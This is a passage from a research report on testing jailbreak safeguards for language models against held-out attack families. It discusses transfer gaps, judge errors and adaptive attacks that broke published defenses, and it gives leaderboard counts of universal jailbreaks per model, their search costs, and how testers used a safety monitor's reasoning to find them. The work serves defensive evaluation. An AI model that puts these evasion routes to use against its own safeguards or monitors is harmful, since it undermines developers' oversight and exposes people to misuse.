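When a researcher holds out one dataset, another with the same kind of attack may remain in training. Fomin measured the effect by holding out whole categories as well as single datasets. The table gives the probe's accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B in percent.

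| Category | One dataset held out at a time | Whole category held out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 71.1 | 44.6 |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8 | 69.8 |
| Prompt injections | 62.3 | 61.6 |
| Harmless prompts | 94.2 | 90.5 |

AdvBench and HarmBench, the two datasets of plain harmful requests, are so similar that the probe could still learn from one what such requests look like when the other was held out. Accuracy collapsed only when both were held out. Training on the other jailbreak datasets hardly improved accuracy on a held-out one. On one prompt-injection dataset, accuracy rose by 9.9 points when the other injection datasets were left out of training.

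A test of how a safeguard handles a new kind of attack should therefore hold out the whole category. But Fomin's categories are too broad to test transfer between jailbreak families. The single "jailbreaks" category mixes role-play with prompts in several languages, so the table doesn't show whether training on role-play helps against encoding.

### Where one family ends and another begins

Wang and colleagues sort jailbreaks mainly by how attackers produce them. Their categories are manual, optimized, generated by another model, implicit (for example, a request split into parts) and multi-turn. This rule is easy to apply because every published attack comes with a description of how to produce it. But a safeguard receives only the finished prompt, and two attacks in the same category can be separate families for a particular defense. The rule puts optimized suffixes and AutoDAN in one category,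 yet AlphaSteer, trained on suffixes alone, stayed weak against AutoDAN until Chen and colleagues added AutoDAN to the training.

This suggests a practical way to test where one attack family ends and another begins. The tester trains a safeguard on attack A alone and measures how often attack B succeeds, then trains it on B and measures B's success rate again. If the two rates are close, A and B belong to the same family. The tester should use a different safeguard from the one under evaluation, because choosing families for poor transfer on the evaluated safeguard would guarantee that it shows a transfer gap.

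It is easy to define families too narrowly. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested jailbreak detectors on what it calls twelve families, taken from an earlier detector's release. Three of the twelve use the same persuasion method, with prompts written by three different language models. Training on one model's prompts and testing on another's would show only how a safeguard handles new examples of a known family. A fourth family consisted of variations on a single harmful request, so Tehabsim and colleagues built a version with 850 different requests.

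*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) held out each of four attack families in turn, and its detector still caught 99.98% of attacks on average with no false alarms. All four families are designed to make a model reveal its system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions, and the detector may have recognized that common goal. The result is useful for protecting a system prompt, but it doesn't contradict the large gaps found elsewhere, because those tests used attacks with less in common.

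Families can also overlap or contain one another, which was the point of the containment objection to perceptual adversarial training. A role-play prompt written in cipher belongs to both the role-play and encoding families. To hold out the encoding family, a tester has to remove every training prompt that uses any encoding, including those that combine it with another kind of attack.

Attack families can overlap in ways that their prompts don't show. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, point out that many automated attacks optimize a prompt until the model begins its answer with a particular compliant phrase. R2D2's developers trained it against suffixes optimized in this way. It is relatively resistant to AutoDAN, which optimizes for the same phrases, but remains vulnerable to PAIR, which depends on them much less. Holding out AutoDAN would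 therefore be a weak test of R2D2, even though AutoDAN's fluent prompts look nothing like the suffixes used in training.

Testers should also keep the harmful goals the same when they change the attack family. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) holds out goals instead of attack types and reports a small loss in most cases, which is evidence about new kinds of harm rather than new types of attack. If both change, as they may have in Young's study of safeguard classifiers, nobody can tell which one caused the loss.

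The developer of a safeguard should not draw the boundaries between attack families, because drawing them narrowly can make the safeguard's transfer gap look small. An outside tester should write down the rule for grouping attacks and the list of families before seeing any results, then publish both with the results.

### Mechanism or date of publication

Testers can hold out attacks by how they work or by when they appeared. Holding out every encoding attack, for example, shows how well a safeguard works against attacks unlike those it was trained on, but it is artificial because a real developer would know about encoding and train against it. A cutoff date, as in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, makes the test more realistic, but the result then depends on which attacks people published after that date. If they published only variations on old ideas, even a safeguard that generalizes poorly will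 do well.

Labeling each attack with its mechanism and date lets testers use the same collection to hold out attacks either by mechanism or by date. If a safeguard does much worse on held-out mechanisms but only slightly worse on later attacks, it has held up mainly because attackers have tried little that is new, and that may change.

Whichever rule the tester follows, the developer must not use the held-out attacks to make any choice, including which examples to train on, which layer to read, what threshold to set and when to stop training.

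### Keeping the test attacks private

Once a test set is public, developers can train on it, perhaps by accident, as may have happened with the public prompts in Young's study. A private set avoids this problem at first but becomes less reliable with use, because a developer who gets a score after every change can tune the safeguard to the set without reading a single prompt. The tester can limit the number of runs and replace some of the attacks each time.

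Testing a hosted model also exposes the prompts to the company that runs it. Unless the company agrees not to keep them, the test set is no longer private after its first use.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Outsiders noticed the repeated persuasion method and the single-request family because those attacks were public. A tester could publish the family definitions, the number of prompts and a few examples of each family, let independent reviewers see the rest, and release the whole set once it is no longer used for testing.

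### Fixing the false refusal rate

A detector with a lower threshold catches more attacks of every kind, so comparisons are meaningful only at the same false refusal rate. If a developer is willing to block a share $\alpha$ of harmless prompts, the threshold should be the score that a share $\alpha$ of those prompts exceed.

Changing a detector's threshold can reverse which of two detectors catches more jailbreaks. Fomin compared the probe with Prompt Guard 2, Meta's jailbreak detector. At its default threshold, the probe caught 71.2% of jailbreaks and Prompt Guard 2 caught 48.5%, but the probe also blocked 6.8% of harmless prompts, compared with 0.4% for Prompt Guard 2. When Fomin raised the probe's threshold until it also blocked 0.4% of harmless prompts, it caught 20.4% of jailbreaks, less than half as many as Prompt Guard 2.

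The harmless prompts used to set the threshold have to resemble the prompts that real users send. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds to block 5% of prompts from a tidy collection of instructions, but one detector then blocked 11.6% to 27.2% of real users' prompts, depending on the model it was reading. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a threshold that blocked 1% of a general collection blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in a jailbreak benchmark. The tester should therefore measure how many harmless prompts are blocked in a separate sample of realistic traffic.

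Testers should report detection at several false refusal rates, because a high AUC or a result at a single threshold can be misleading. One detector had an AUC of 0.942 for a group of suffix attacks on Llama-2, but it caught only 11.4% of them when it blocked 5.4% of real users' prompts, and all of them when it blocked 7.6%. At the strictest setting, a target false refusal rate of 1%, none of the four detectors that use a model's internals caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average.

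Refusal training has no threshold to adjust, so the best a tester can do is report both rates for each version of the model and compare versions with similar false refusal rates.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical test, a developer builds a safeguard five times, leaving out a different attack family each time, and sets every version to the same false refusal rate. The tester then attacks each version 100 times with the family left out of it, using a different harmful request each time.

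| Held-out family | Attack success rate (%) | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 5 | 2–11 |
| Role-play | 12 | 6–20 |
| Optimized suffixes | 20 | 13–29 |
| Encoding | 48 | 38–58 |
| Many-turn conversations | 35 | 26–45 |

The mean is 24%. New examples of families that were in training succeed 3% of the time, so the transfer gap is

$$\frac{5+12+20+48+35}{5}-3=21\ \text{percentage points}.$$

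An attacker who is free to choose a family will choose encoding, so the relevant success rate for that attacker is 48%, not 24%. The image benchmark's mUAR averages over attacks in the same way and can hide a weak spot just as easily. An attacker who can try all five families on the same request does at least as well as with encoding alone. If success with one family were independent of success with the others, at least one would work for

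$$1-(0.95\times0.88\times0.80\times0.52\times0.65)\approx 77\%$$

of requests. Running all the families on the same requests would let the tester measure this instead of assuming independence, provided that a single version of the safeguard faces them all.

The mean also depends on how the tester divides attacks into families. If the tester split encoding into three families, each with a success rate of 48%, the mean would rise to 31% even though the safeguard had not changed. The worst figure would stay the same.

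These results describe a way of building safeguards rather than the released product, which the developer would normally train on all five families. That product's weakness against a sixth family might be smaller or larger than 21 points. Adding a family can also make a safeguard worse at catching others. When Tehabsim and colleagues added reference examples resembling one group of suffix attacks to a detector for Llama-3, its detection rate for that group rose from 0.2% to 100%, but its average for the other eleven groups fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. A developer who fixes the encoding problem should therefore run the other tests again.

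### How many attempts are enough

The intervals in the table come from the Clopper–Pearson formula, which Beyer and colleagues recommend for this purpose. For $k$ successes in $n$ attempts, the 95% interval runs from

$$B(0.025;\,k,\,n-k+1)\quad\text{to}\quad B(0.975;\,k+1,\,n-k),$$

where $B(q;a,b)$ is the value below which a beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$ has probability $q$. Five successes in 100 attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

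A safeguard that stops all 100 attacks in a test might still let through about 3 in 100. If attacks truly succeed at rate $p$, the chance of seeing no success in 100 attempts is $(1-p)^{100}$, which stays above 5% until $p$ reaches about 3%. Beyer and colleagues note that the common public datasets have only 100 to 500 harmful prompts.

In the example, the tester can't be sure that encoding is worse than many-turn conversations, because the 13-point difference could just barely be due to chance. The highest of several noisy figures also tends to be an overestimate, so the tester should repeat the worst family's test with new prompts before publishing the 48%.

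The mean is accurate to within about 3.5 points for these five families, but it is a much less reliable estimate for other families. If the five were a random sample of all families, the 95% interval for the mean across all families would run from roughly 2% to 46%. Testing more families would narrow this interval, but more attempts per family would hardly help. Even this interval is optimistic, because testers choose families they already know about.

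These calculations assume that the attempts are independent and that the attack works as intended. A hundred attempts based on one harmful request give much less information than a hundred based on different requests. A faulty attack can also make a safeguard look stronger than it is. Beyer and colleagues found that mishandling an invisible space character cut the success rate of a suffix attack by 28%. Running each attack on the undefended model first would reveal most of these faults.

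### Errors by automated judges

Few testers can afford to have people read thousands of answers, so they usually leave the decision to an automated judge. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges with human labels on two sets of answers. The best, JADES, wrongly counted 5.8% of failed attacks as successes on one set and 3.9% on the other. JailbreakBench's judge did much worse on the harder set, where more than a third of the successes it reported were not successes according to people. (One of the two sets came from JADES's own developers, but JADES also did best on the other.)

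Even a good judge distorts the transfer gap. If it recognizes a share $t$ of real successes and wrongly counts a share $f$ of failures as successes, a true success rate $a$ appears as

$$\hat a=t\,a+f\,(1-a).$$

Suppose $t$ is 90% and $f$ is 6%. In the worked example, the 3% for seen families would appear as 8.5% and the mean of 24% as 26.2%, so the gap would shrink from 21 points to less than 18. The success rate of paraphrase would double from 5% to about 10%, and most of the reported successes would be errors.

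The formula assumes that the judge makes the same errors for every family, which is unlikely. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on more than five million answers and found that the attack success rates measured with them differed by up to 25% for some attacks. A difference of that size could create a transfer gap or hide one. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 answers by hand for each new attack or defense.

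*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judges with 6,642 human labels and reports accuracy only slightly better than chance on average. Its labels cover only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, so the result applies to difficult cases rather than all answers. Difficult cases matter most, however, for attacks that make many attempts at each request, because the judge can err on every attempt. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of failed attempts at random, an attacker who never succeeds will still appear to have succeeded on 63% of requests after 100 attempts at each. Testers should therefore give every family the same number of attempts.

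Researchers also disagree about what counts as a successful attack. Tehabsim and colleagues reread 40 answers that a standard judge had marked as harmful, and only three met their stricter standard of giving help that someone could act on. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, human labelers could mark an answer as harmful even if its instructions would not have worked. A tester has to choose one standard and apply it to both seen and held-out families.

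### What "unseen" can mean for a pretrained model

Most safeguards for language models start from a foundation model, whose training text may include jailbreak papers, forum posts and datasets of attacks. Holding an attack family out of the safeguard's own training doesn't remove it from that text. Outsiders usually can't check whether the family is there, because few developers publish all their training data. Even with access, searching for exact copies of the test prompts would miss paraphrases and descriptions of the attack.

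A model can be familiar with an attack without having been trained to resist it. For example, a cipher attack works only on a model that can read the cipher. Training spoils the test if it includes examples in which the attack is refused or carries a label such as "jailbreak". Such examples are most likely to occur in refusal training, which developers rarely disclose in full.

A tester can verify only that nobody used the held-out family to build or tune the safeguard after starting from a given foundation model. This claim is more useful with a controlled comparison, in which the developer trains two safeguards from the same foundation model with the same amount of data, one with the family and one without. Both inherit whatever the foundation model had already learned, so the difference in attack success shows what training on the family adds.

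Testers can also invent an attack family, as Li and colleagues did with artificial encodings. An encoding created after a model was trained can't have appeared in the training data, though it may resemble others that did. Attacks published after the model's training cutoff are less certain to be new to it, since they may reuse older techniques.

If a model has been exposed to a held-out attack family without the testers knowing, that family will usually look easier to stop than a new one would be. A large transfer gap is therefore still good evidence of a weakness, even if nobody can prove the family was unseen. A small gap is harder to interpret, because it could mean either that protection transfers well or that the model had already been exposed to the attack.

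## Does a held-out test show what an attacker who adapts can do?

A held-out test can prove that a safeguard is weak, but a good score doesn't show that the safeguard will withstand an attacker who studies it and keeps adjusting. A test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 1,500 combinations of mostly public techniques found no universal jailbreak, but government testers who could adapt their attacks found universal jailbreaks in every round.

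### Why a good score sets no limit

Nobody designs held-out attacks to beat the particular safeguard under test. A determined attacker can see what gets blocked, change it and try again, and needs only one method that works. Let $s(a)$ be the share of harmful requests on which attack $a$ succeeds, $H$ the set of held-out attacks, and $A$ the set of all attacks that someone could come up with. Since $A$ contains $H$,

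$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{a\in H}s(a)\;\le\;\max_{a\in H}s(a)\;\le\;\max_{a\in A}s(a).$$

The test measures the first two quantities, but the attacker is looking for the third. However varied $H$ is, the test gives only a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve.

Image researchers learned this from a series of broken defenses. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. A year later, with Anish Athalye, they warned that defenses can look strong only because they obscure the gradients that attacks follow. This happened with Tramèr and Boneh's classifier of handwritten digits. Tramèr and others were still breaking published defenses in 2020. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues note that variants of simple, known attacks regularly defeated defenses from top conferences during this period.

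ImageNet-UA partly addresses this problem, because its held-out distortions are new to the classifier but are still optimized against it. Most held-out tests of language models use fixed prompts that aren't adjusted to the model being tested, so they are closer to the random fog and snow that made adversarial training look harmful.

### Twelve defenses under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues retested 12 published defenses for language models, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Most of the rates rose above 90% when they adapted their attacks to each defense. The rate for MetaSecAlign rose from 2% on a benchmark's fixed attacks to 96% on adapted ones. PIGuard, a detector, did somewhat better than the others, but attacks still succeeded against it 71% of the time.

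Only two of the 12 defenses were tested against jailbreaks. RPO, which adds an optimized safety instruction to the prompt, failed on up to 98% of requests. Circuit Breakers, which changes the model through further training, failed on 100% of the requests from HarmBench. The other ten were tested against prompt injections, which are a different problem, so their results are weaker evidence about jailbreaks. An injected instruction to delete a file could be legitimate in another setting, so a detector has little evidence of an attack. A jailbreak is an attempt to get something that the developer wants the model to refuse in any setting, and an output classifier may recognize it in the answer.

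Nasr and colleagues also tested only whether an attack would succeed, not how hard the defenses are to break. They gave the attacker plenty of computing power, so a defense that falls in five minutes can have the same 96% attack success rate as one that falls after days of computation.

The results of adaptive tests also depend on who runs them. On a selected set of scenarios, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the people in a red-teaming competition collectively succeeded every time. If the researchers had relied on the search alone, they would have overestimated some of the defenses. An adaptive test that fails to break a safeguard therefore also sets no firm limit on what an attacker can do, because it covers only part of $A$. Nasr and colleagues accept this, and say the most an evaluation can do is try hard to break a defense and fail.

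### What a failed test shows

A failed held-out test is enough to show that a safeguard needs work, even if nobody has developed a stronger attack. If a fixed set of encoded requests succeeds half the time, an attacker who adapts can succeed at least as often by copying those requests.

FAR.AI's leaderboard shows how much a fixed test can find. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 random combinations of techniques and 500 chosen by experts against each of four models. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it passed FAR.AI's 75% threshold in even one of five domains.

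| Model | Found among 1,000 random combinations | Found among 500 expert combinations | Total | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if any exist |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if any exist |

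The experts had not optimized their combinations for any particular model, but 77% of them worked as universal jailbreaks on Grok and 46% did on Gemini. These combinations mostly did better where random search had done better, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between the two success rates across the ten pairings of these two models with the five domains. A developer could therefore have found the weakest domains with random combinations alone.

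The techniques in this test were not strictly held out, because most came from public sources and the developers may have trained their safeguards against them. The failures therefore reflect worse on the safeguards, and the two clean results are less informative about unforeseen attacks.

Running the same attacks on every model also lets researchers compare models. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of expert-built universal jailbreaks in biology fell from 10 to 0, while the numbers in the other four domains stayed about the same or rose. Adaptive campaigns are harder to compare, because one team may have tried harder than another.

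Many real attackers probably don't adapt much. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's own announcement, some of the successful jailbreaks used building blocks from public forums and code repositories that a person could find in about fifteen minutes. Nasr and colleagues think detectors are worth having against unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers, even though their attacks beat every detector they tested. This offers little reassurance to a developer worried about a well-funded group. But such a group could also switch to whichever model is easiest to jailbreak, and finding a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks on Grok 4.5 cost only about $24.

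Held-out families can also reveal weaknesses that an adaptive test misses. In Jain and colleagues' tests, the perplexity filter did well against suffixes tuned to beat it, but readable attacks pass such filters without tuning. Adapting within one family and trying other families test different parts of $A$. Fomin, who held out whole datasets, calls the two kinds of test complementary.

### Two results for GPT-5.6 Sol

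The zero for GPT-5.6 Sol seems to conflict with press reports from August 2026 that the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in the same model. The institute announces its findings on its blog, but the blog's index lists no post about these jailbreaks. OpenAI, the model's developer, gives the details in a short passage of its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The table compares the two tests.

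| | Timm and colleagues | AISI, as reported by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Domains | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, cyber | Findings reported for cyber only |
| Time | Week of July 13, 2026 | Several rounds, reported on July 9, 2026 |
| Attacks | 1,500 fixed combinations | Developed over repeated rounds against this system |
| Feedback used to improve the attacks | None | Safety monitor's reasoning and live classifier labels |
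| Result | No universal jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours |

Unlike an ordinary attacker, the institute's testers could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy it enforced, and they could see immediately how the classifiers had labeled a message. An outsider who needs many attempts also risks losing the account, since OpenAI can restrict or ban users who keep crossing its thresholds. The testers showed that universal jailbreaks existed, but a criminal might not have found them in hours.

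The system also changed between the tests. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the reported jailbreaks before launch, so FAR.AI may have faced stronger safeguards. AISI still expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

The published details also don't show whether the institute used new techniques or carefully adjusted old ones. If it adjusted old ones, a fixed test missed them because it couldn't adapt. If it used new ones, a more varied set of held-out attacks might have caught the weakness. A tester could separate these explanations by giving the same team two sessions of equal length, one restricted to FAR.AI's techniques and one unrestricted.

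Results for GPT-5.5, the previous model, were similarly split. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI developed a jailbreak in six hours that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak in this model either. Here too, OpenAI had updated the safeguards after hearing from AISI, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version.

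Even for fixed combinations, FAR.AI's zero is a weaker result than it sounds. The toolkit allows more than 100 million combinations. If the 1,000 random ones were a representative sample, finding none is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to

$$1-0.05^{1/1000}\approx 0.3\%,$$

or about 300,000 universal jailbreaks among 100 million combinations, many of them near-copies of each other. The 500 expert combinations make such a high rate less plausible, but they can't rule it out, because the experts concentrated on a small set of techniques.

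The test also leaves out every attack that searches against a live model. Timm and colleagues excluded Boundary Point Jailbreaking, for example, which AISI introduced in February 2026 as an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The $14,000 figure for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 is therefore a lower bound for someone who searches at random with FAR.AI's toolkit. A specialist charging $500 an hour could work on an adaptive attack for three eight-hour days for $12,000.

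OpenAI's own search shows that adaptation doesn't guarantee a strong test. The company used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, then tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With the safeguards' blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% without a jailbreak, so the jailbreak hardly damaged its abilities. With blocking on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0%. AISI's jailbreaks supported long tasks such as developing exploits and appeared to preserve the model's abilities on public benchmarks. The institute's access to the monitor's reasoning may explain much of the difference, and the two efforts may have faced different versions of the safeguards. But a developer who relied only on the automated search would have underestimated what a skilled team could do.

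### Attackers that are both new and adaptive

A tester can use both unfamiliar attacks and adaptive ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two tests of a newer model, both run without the classifiers and other safeguards that protect it in use.

One is a fixed set of prompts written by attacker models, language models instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to create training data. Astra refused more of the prompts than its predecessors did, but as OpenAI points out, this was to be expected because the attackers had aimed the prompts at those predecessors.

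The other test is closer to ImageNet-UA. The attackers hold a conversation with Astra, read its answers and change their strategy, and OpenAI held these attackers out of training too. The model passes only if it resists every attempt, so its score depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. If attempts were independent, an attack that works once in 200 attempts would succeed at least once in 500 attempts 92% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since an attacker can learn from failures and a model that resists one attempt may resist similar ones, so it is better to run all the attempts than to extrapolate from a single one.

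Astra did better than earlier models on this test. OpenAI considers this promising evidence that Astra's training generalizes, because the attackers were quite different from those used in training. It is better evidence than a score on fixed prompts, though OpenAI chose the attackers and ran the test itself. Two attacker models can find the same technique, so holding out an attacker does not necessarily hold out an attack family. Someone would have to sort the successful conversations by technique to see how much of the test was new to Astra.

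Held-out attacks are also useful after a developer fixes a jailbreak found by an adaptive test. OpenAI reports that further changes to GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards reduced the success rate of its best automated jailbreak from 10.0% to 0%. This result is for the attack that prompted the changes, so it doesn't show whether related attacks still work. A tester could write variants of a reported jailbreak before the fix, keep them from the developer and run them afterwards. If the variants still succeed, the fix blocked one example without removing the underlying weakness.

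## Should held-out attack families be a standard part of safeguard testing?

Held-out attack families should be a standard part of testing safeguard classifiers, because a developer can fairly easily retrain a classifier without one family and see which of that family's attacks get through. The case is weaker for a finished product, since a tester needs attacks that the developer has never trained on, and these may be scarce. A good result doesn't prove that the classifier or the product is safe. Most current tests measure something else, such as how well a model resists known attacks or how dangerous a particular jailbreak is.

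### What developers and official bodies test now

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran regression tests, which rerun jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that they no longer work. It also ran new rounds of automated attacks with its latest attacker models. Regression tests are worth running because a fix can stop working when a developer trains a new model, but they use only attacks the developer already knows. The new automated attacks test for unforeseen attacks only if the attacker models find techniques that were missing from Astra's training.

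OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but the average doesn't show whether Astra resists every kind of attack equally well. If the set had ten equally large attack families, Astra would score 91.5% whether it failed on 8.5% of requests in each family or refused everything in nine families and failed on 85% of requests in the tenth.

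Anthropic's risk report has sections on bug bounties, rapid response and "highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks", including evidence on whether these jailbreaks have been fixed and how available they are. Anthropic has good reason to focus on public jailbreaks when estimating present danger, since many attackers will use whatever they can find. But public jailbreaks can't show how a safeguard would handle an unforeseen attack.

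The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends practices for testing safeguards and comes with a template of questions for developers. AISI hopes both will help standardize evaluations. Questions about which attack families a developer kept out of training, and how the safeguard did against each, would fit naturally in such a template. Developers could also commit to held-out tests in their safety frameworks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample of such a framework, based mainly on the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

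In *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, MLCommons has proposed an industry-standard "Resilience Gap", which compares a model's safety with and without a jailbreak. The transfer gap instead compares its safety against attacks from familiar and held-out families. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2% of plain requests, 5% of requests disguised in ways it was trained on and 40% of requests disguised in other ways. A benchmark that used only the familiar disguises would show a Resilience Gap of 3 points and miss the transfer gap of 35 points. MLCommons plans to include attacks from every branch of its taxonomy, so its benchmark would be less likely to miss such a gap, but developers can also train on every branch.

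### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

Under FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published in July 2026, developers should defend against jailbreak techniques that are already documented. Under version 1.0, no known or easily discovered form of these techniques should reliably get a model to give usable help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

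Timm and colleagues list 67 techniques: 23 core strategies that carry the harmful request, 21 additions such as personas, 17 transformations such as encodings, and 6 scripted follow-up messages. They mostly adapted published techniques instead of copying published prompts, because developers patch prompts that circulate widely. The standard therefore tests new examples and combinations of known techniques, not held-out families. Timm and colleagues also suggest generating millions of these attacks as data for building safeguards, which would be a good use of the toolkit but would put every listed technique into the training data.

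The scoring is also unsuitable for measuring a transfer gap. FAR.AI tests each combination in three stages, separately for each model and domain:

1. The combination faces 8 harmful requests and must succeed on at least half.
2. It then faces 24 new requests and must again succeed on at least half.
3. Finally, it faces all 72 requests in the domain. If it succeeds on at least 75%, it counts as a universal jailbreak.

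The first stage takes 60,000 prompts per model, whereas running all 1,500 combinations on all 360 requests would take 540,000. Starting with this smaller stage is an efficient way to find reusable attacks. But if every attack in a family succeeded on 60% of requests, the family would produce no universal jailbreaks, the same result as a family that never worked.

Errors by the automated judge make the threshold even stricter. When FAR.AI checked 600 answers by hand, it found that the judge had missed 23.6% of real successes and counted 2.3% of failures as successes. If those rates applied equally to every attack, an attack would need a true success rate of about 98% to reach the 75% threshold. The error rates probably vary between attacks, and the judge missed only 11.4% of successes in the cyber domain. Still, Timm and colleagues acknowledge that there may be more jailbreaks than they counted.

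The standard still serves its main purpose of showing whether a developer has adopted defenses that its competitors already use. A model that fails can be broken with documented techniques. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the standard as a floor, and FAR.AI intends to raise it as attacks and defenses change.

Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro did badly in these tests. According to WIRED, Rohin Shah, the company's director of AGI safety and alignment, said the results aren't a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety because jailbreaks differ in severity. A count of universal jailbreaks does ignore those differences.

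### Rating a jailbreak after someone finds it

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026 to measure severity. It covers jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, an assessor gives each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3:

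| Dimension | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models or tools | About as capable as the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works across at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to steer it | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
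| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two scores measure severity and the other two measure likelihood. Together they give a rating from low to critical, but capability gain limits how far the other scores can move the rating. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the draft before then. Kumari says in *Explained* that the draft is meant to give companies a common measure and help them see which vulnerabilities need attention.

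The draft closely resembles one that Anthropic published in July. Anthropic's version also scores four dimensions and adds them up to give a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the last. Assessors can raise the level, for instance when no quick fix exists, but they can't lower it.

Both frameworks measure how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond the tools attackers already have. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before it became public would have been severe. The same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell, even though the safeguard would have failed in the same way both times.

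A severity rating therefore can't replace a held-out test. A safeguard may miss a whole attack family while each jailbreak in it rates zero, because the model can't give attackers anything they couldn't get elsewhere. That weakness will matter once the same safeguard is used on a more capable model. Attacks that are easier to find also get higher ratings. Under Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak scores zero for discoverability if it took months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter has kept it confidential. Secrecy lowers an attack's rating, even though it makes the attack useful for a held-out test.

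### The case for a standard

The best-supported argument for a standard is that nobody can currently compare developers' claims. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organization GovAI, points out that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how they compare across models. FAR.AI adds that developers usually compare a new model with their own previous one. Astra's improvement from 59% to 91.5% is one such comparison, and it can't be compared with a competitor's figure on different attacks.

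A model's general capability is a poor guide to how well it resists jailbreaks, so safeguards need to be measured directly. Davies reports that scores on capability benchmarks account for less than a tenth of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks ($R^2 = 0.097$). Davies attributes improvements in resistance to investment in engineering, but a buyer can't see how much a developer has invested or whether the work covered more than the best-known attacks.

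Researchers at FAR.AI and GovAI argue for common standards in general, and any shared test would make claims easier to compare. Held-out families matter because developers can tune a safeguard to a fixed test. Young's classifiers did far worse on new prompts than on public ones, though tuning to public prompts may be only part of the reason. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) tests refusals for a similar weakness. It rewrites harmful tasks from an MLCommons benchmark in styles drawn from the humanities, keeping the intent the same. If a model refuses the original but answers the rewritten version, its refusal depended on the wording.

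Requiring held-out tests would also reveal narrow defenses before release, when developers can still change the design. No named source seems to make this argument in quite this form, but two cases support it. R2D2's developers discovered its weakness against PAIR and TAP because they tested it on several attack families. The perplexity filter's first testers used only suffixes, so others had to discover its weakness.

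Held-out results would also fill a gap in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers and outside researchers have begun documenting their safeguards in ways inspired by safety cases. A safety case has to cover attacks that nobody has seen yet, and results on known attacks can't support that part of the argument.

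### Objections and replies

The most practical objection is that a held-out set stops being held out once developers have seen it. Scale Labs, which runs the public safeguard leaderboard FORTRESS, adds private prompts to its public ones to prevent this. But that solves only part of the problem. If a standard names encoding as an attack family, every developer will train on encodings, and even secret encoded requests will then be only new examples of a familiar family.

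This objection is much weaker when the developer chooses which attack family to hold out. A developer can train a classifier on every family except encoding, then test it on encoded requests. The test set can be entirely public because the developer has deliberately left that family out of this version's training. The result measures how well the developer's method of building classifiers generalizes, not how secure the released product is.

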